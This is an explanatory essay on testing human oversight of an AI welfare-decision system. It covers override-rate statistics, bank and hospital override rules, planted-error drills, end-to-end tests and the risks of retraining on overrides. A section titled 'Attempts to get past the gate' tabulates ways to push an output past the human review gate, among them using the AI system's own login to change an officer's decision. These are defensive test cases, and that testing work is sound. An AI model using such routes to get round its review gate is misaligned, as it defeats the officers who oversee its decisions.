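The random officer nearly doubles the error rate, yet her override rate is identical. The calculation again assumes only two possible answers, so every override either corrects an error or introduces one. If officers set an amount of money, they can also replace one wrong figure with another.

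The earlier formula for the error rate after review can be rewritten using the override rate r. With e as the system's error rate and c as the share of errors the officer catches, it becomes

e + r − 2ec.

With an error rate (e) of 5% and an override rate (r) of 4.9%, the error rate after overrides can be anywhere from 0.1%, if every override is right, to 9.9%, if every override is wrong. The override rate can't narrow that range, because the share of overrides that are right (c) doesn't depend on it.

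A manager who sees only the override rate also can't tell whether a fall comes from a better model or a tired officer. If a better model cuts the system's errors from 5% to 1%, the careful officer's override rate falls to about 2.6%, and 2.4% of decisions end up wrong. If the model stays the same but she gets tired, catching 22% of errors and overriding 1.5% of correct outputs, her rate falls to nearly the same level, 2.5%, but 5.3% of decisions end up wrong.

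The override rate is more useful for finding faults. If officers override 40% of recommendations on applications with insurance payouts and 4% of the others, somebody should check how the system handles payouts. A rate of zero is also informative when the agency knows the system makes errors.

To estimate c, the agency has to find out which decisions were right. A second officer could recheck all 490 overrides in 98 hours and a random 500 of the 9,510 accepted outputs in another 100, without seeing the score or the first decision. If she finds ten errors among the 500, the true error rate among all accepted outputs is probably between 1% and 3.6%, which would mean the first officer catches between 47% and 76% of the system's errors. That range is wide for nearly 200 hours of work, but the agency can't estimate c from the override rate alone.

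### What banks and hospitals measure

Banks in the EU may use their own models to rate borrowers when calculating how much capital they need, and staff can override the ratings. Article 172(3) of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), known as the Capital Requirements Regulation, governs these overrides. The version in UK law on 1 January 2024 requires a bank to document when staff may override a rating's inputs or outputs and who approves the override. The bank must also record each override and the person responsible, then analyse how the overridden loans perform, including separately for each person. The EU has its own current version, and gesetze.legal's *Artikel 172 CRR (VO (EU) 2013/575)* gives a different paragraph 1, so a bank in the EU should check paragraph 3 there too.

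This goes well beyond Article 12 of the AI Act, which doesn't require anyone to check whether overrides improved anything. The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, gives more detail in its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment of defaulted assets* (2017). The section that appears in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) separates overrides of inputs from overrides of outputs. The welfare agency could use the same distinction. An officer who corrects the €2,400 and has the system score the application again has found a fault in the data, while one who leaves the figure alone and enters "grant" may know something that the model doesn't take into account.

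*Human Judgement*, an Open Risk Manual wiki page that seems to follow these guidelines, recommends that banks compare a model's performance before and after overrides. If there are many overrides, the bank should improve the model, and if they make its predictions much worse, the bank should correct how staff use overrides.

A question published by the EBA describes how such a comparison can reveal a bias. Suppose the model predicts that 4% of 2,000 borrowers will default, and staff move them all to a grade with an expected default rate of 2%. If 60 of them default, the actual rate is 3%. The staff were right that the borrowers were safer than the model predicted, but they adjusted too far.

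Measuring each officer separately takes more data. If the welfare agency's four officers make 490 overrides a month, each averages about 122. If 61% of one officer's overrides are right, chance alone could move her monthly figure by about nine points either way. The agency should wait several months before comparing officers, and should allow for differences in the files they get.

Hospitals have long measured overrides too. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and they can usually dismiss the warnings. Published override rates commonly range from about 50% to more than 90% of alerts. These rates don't show whether the overrides were right, so researchers also have clinicians review patients' records to judge them. The results depend heavily on the type of alert. A doctor is often right to dismiss an allergy warning if the patient has already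 taken the drug safely, but ignoring a warning about kidney function can lead to an overdose.

A high override rate may mean that the alerts are bad. If doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts and are right to do so 810 times, the other 90 overrides are the dangerous ones. Removing 700 useless alerts would cut the override rate from 90% to 67% without correcting any of those 90, although doctors might read the remaining alerts more carefully.

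### Planted errors and timed drills

In AESIA's "forced error" exercises, the person has to notice a planted error, mark the output as wrong and enter the correct one. The provider supplies the function for running the exercises, and the deployer uses it before launch and again in training. The three steps are worth scoring separately, because an officer may spot a wrong amount but replace it with another wrong amount.

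A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that officers miss few errors. If officers miss a share m of errors, the chance that they catch all of 30 planted ones is (1 − m)³⁰, which is still about 4% when m is 10%. A perfect score on 30 errors is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. As with the files checked before a restart, ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 errors without a single miss. If four officers share the 30 errors, one who catches all eight of hers could still have a miss rate of up to about 31%.

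Files with errors should be about as common in a test as in real work, or officers will expect them. At a 5% error rate, a test with 30 planted errors needs 600 files and 120 hours of review. A test with 300 planted errors would need 1,200 hours, more than the agency's four officers work in a month.

The agency should also count how many of the 570 correct outputs an officer overturns, since an officer who overrides everything will catch all 30 errors. It should include some correct outputs that look suspicious. It should also vary the errors, because a test with 30 misread insurance payouts shows only whether officers can spot that kind of error.

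Timed drills show whether a refusal can be completed in the time available, provided that the agency looks at the slowest result as well as the average. Suppose letters go out after 30 minutes, and nine drills take 6 minutes each but a tenth takes 70 because the deputy has no login. The average is only 12.4 minutes, but in the tenth drill the letters would have gone out before the refusal was complete.

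### Attempts to get past the gate

The software needs a separate test, because testing officers doesn't show whether it carries out their decisions. Someone who did not build the review gate should try to get an output past it, in a copy of the system that can't send real letters or payments.

| Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Send a rejection to the payment system without a release | The payment system refuses it |
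| Use Monday's approval for a score recalculated on Tuesday | The gate holds the new output |
| Change the officer's decision using the AI system's own login | The software denies access |
| Switch off the service that decides which cases to hold | Every case waits |
| Leave a held case until its deadline passes | A second officer gets it and no letter goes out |

These tests need fewer repetitions than tests with planted errors. Software that rejects an instruction once will normally reject it again under the same conditions, whereas an officer may catch an error in the morning and miss the same error in the afternoon. But an update can change the conditions, so the agency should repeat the tests after every release, including releases of the payment software.

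An end-to-end test follows an officer's refusal of a recommendation through to its effects. The agency can create a fictitious household, with a bank account the agency owns, and submit an application that the system will recommend rejecting. An officer then enters "grant". The test passes only if €600 arrives in the account, no rejection letter goes to the printer, the housing office receives no fraud flag and next year's renewal program reads "grant". A second test should let the rejection take effect and then reverse it. The fictitious household has to follow the same route as real ones, because a special test route wouldn't show whether overrides work for real households.

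The agency can run a similar check on real cases by comparing its override log with the payment records at the end of each month. If the log has 490 overrides and only 483 match the payments that followed, seven overrides failed. This comparison takes very little work and finds the missing changes that the draft logging standard treats as events.

### Checklists or experiments

Regulators will have to decide how much of this to demand. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist asks whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has had adequate training. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system while researchers measure whether they notice errors and correct them properly.

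Checklists are cheap and can be the same everywhere, but they may confirm that a measure exists even when it doesn't work. They are also hard to make complete, since one could always add another item, such as the longest permitted shift. Experiments measure what Article 14 is supposed to achieve, but they need people who know how to run them, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them when the software or the staff change. Small companies would find experiments particularly hard to run.

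Neither approach works well where people disagree about the right answer, as they do about fairness. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. The agency can reduce that problem by writing down its pass mark before the test. For example, it could require officers to catch at least 60% of planted errors and overturn no more than 2% of correct outputs.

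Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result, but it seems better to choose the method by what could go wrong, because the worst failures can give a clear result. An agency with a button, a manual and trained officers would pass the checklist even if a nightly job overwrote every override. A checklist is enough to confirm that an officer has written authority to override. Bypass and end-to-end tests can show, with little effort, whether the software carries out her overrides. Only her ability to recognise errors needs an experiment with people, and an agency that makes 120,000 decisions a year can spare the 120 hours. A firm with one recruiter may need to rely on the provider's results and a much smaller test of its own.

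The recruitment checklist is better than a list of boxes to tick because many of its questions begin with "how" and require evidence. But its creators have not yet studied how well it works for real users.

### Retraining on overrides

One item on the same checklist is whether human evaluations that differ from the AI's feed into system updates. A provider that treated all 490 of the careful officer's monthly overrides as corrections would train the system on 190 wrong ones. The 200 errors she accepted would also go into the training data as correct answers.

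Her final decisions are still more accurate than the system's outputs, with 390 errors instead of 500. But her mistakes may follow a harmful pattern. Suppose 100 of the 190 wrong overrides changed a correct "grant" to "reject" for self-employed applicants, whom she tends to distrust. The next version of the model learns to reject similar applicants. She agrees with those rejections, so her override rate falls, and the agency may conclude that the model has improved.

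Waiting for real outcomes doesn't fully solve this, because the agency rarely finds out that it wrongly rejected someone. This selective-labels problem makes the errors in the training data one-sided. Suppose officers grant 6,000 applications and reject 4,000, with 120 mistakes in each group. Later checks find all 120 wrong grants, but only ten of the wrongly rejected applicants appeal. The provider changes 120 labels from "grant" to "reject" and only ten the other way. The corrected data then have 5,890 "grant" labels, although 6,000 applicants qualify. If the provider repeats this with every update, the system will probably become stricter each time.

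Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The wording fits self-updating systems better than systems that providers retrain every few months, but both carry the same risk.

A safer method is to treat an override as a reason to investigate, not as a correct answer. If 40 officers' notes mention insurance payouts, the provider can fix how the software reads income without retraining the model. When the provider needs new training data, independent reviewers should decide a random sample of accepted, overridden and rejected cases without seeing the score or the officer's decision. The provider should keep some of those cases out of training and use them to compare the old and new versions.

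When a new version of the system replaces the old one, officers also need to be tested with new planted errors. They may have learned to distrust the old version on insurance payouts, but the new version will make different mistakes.
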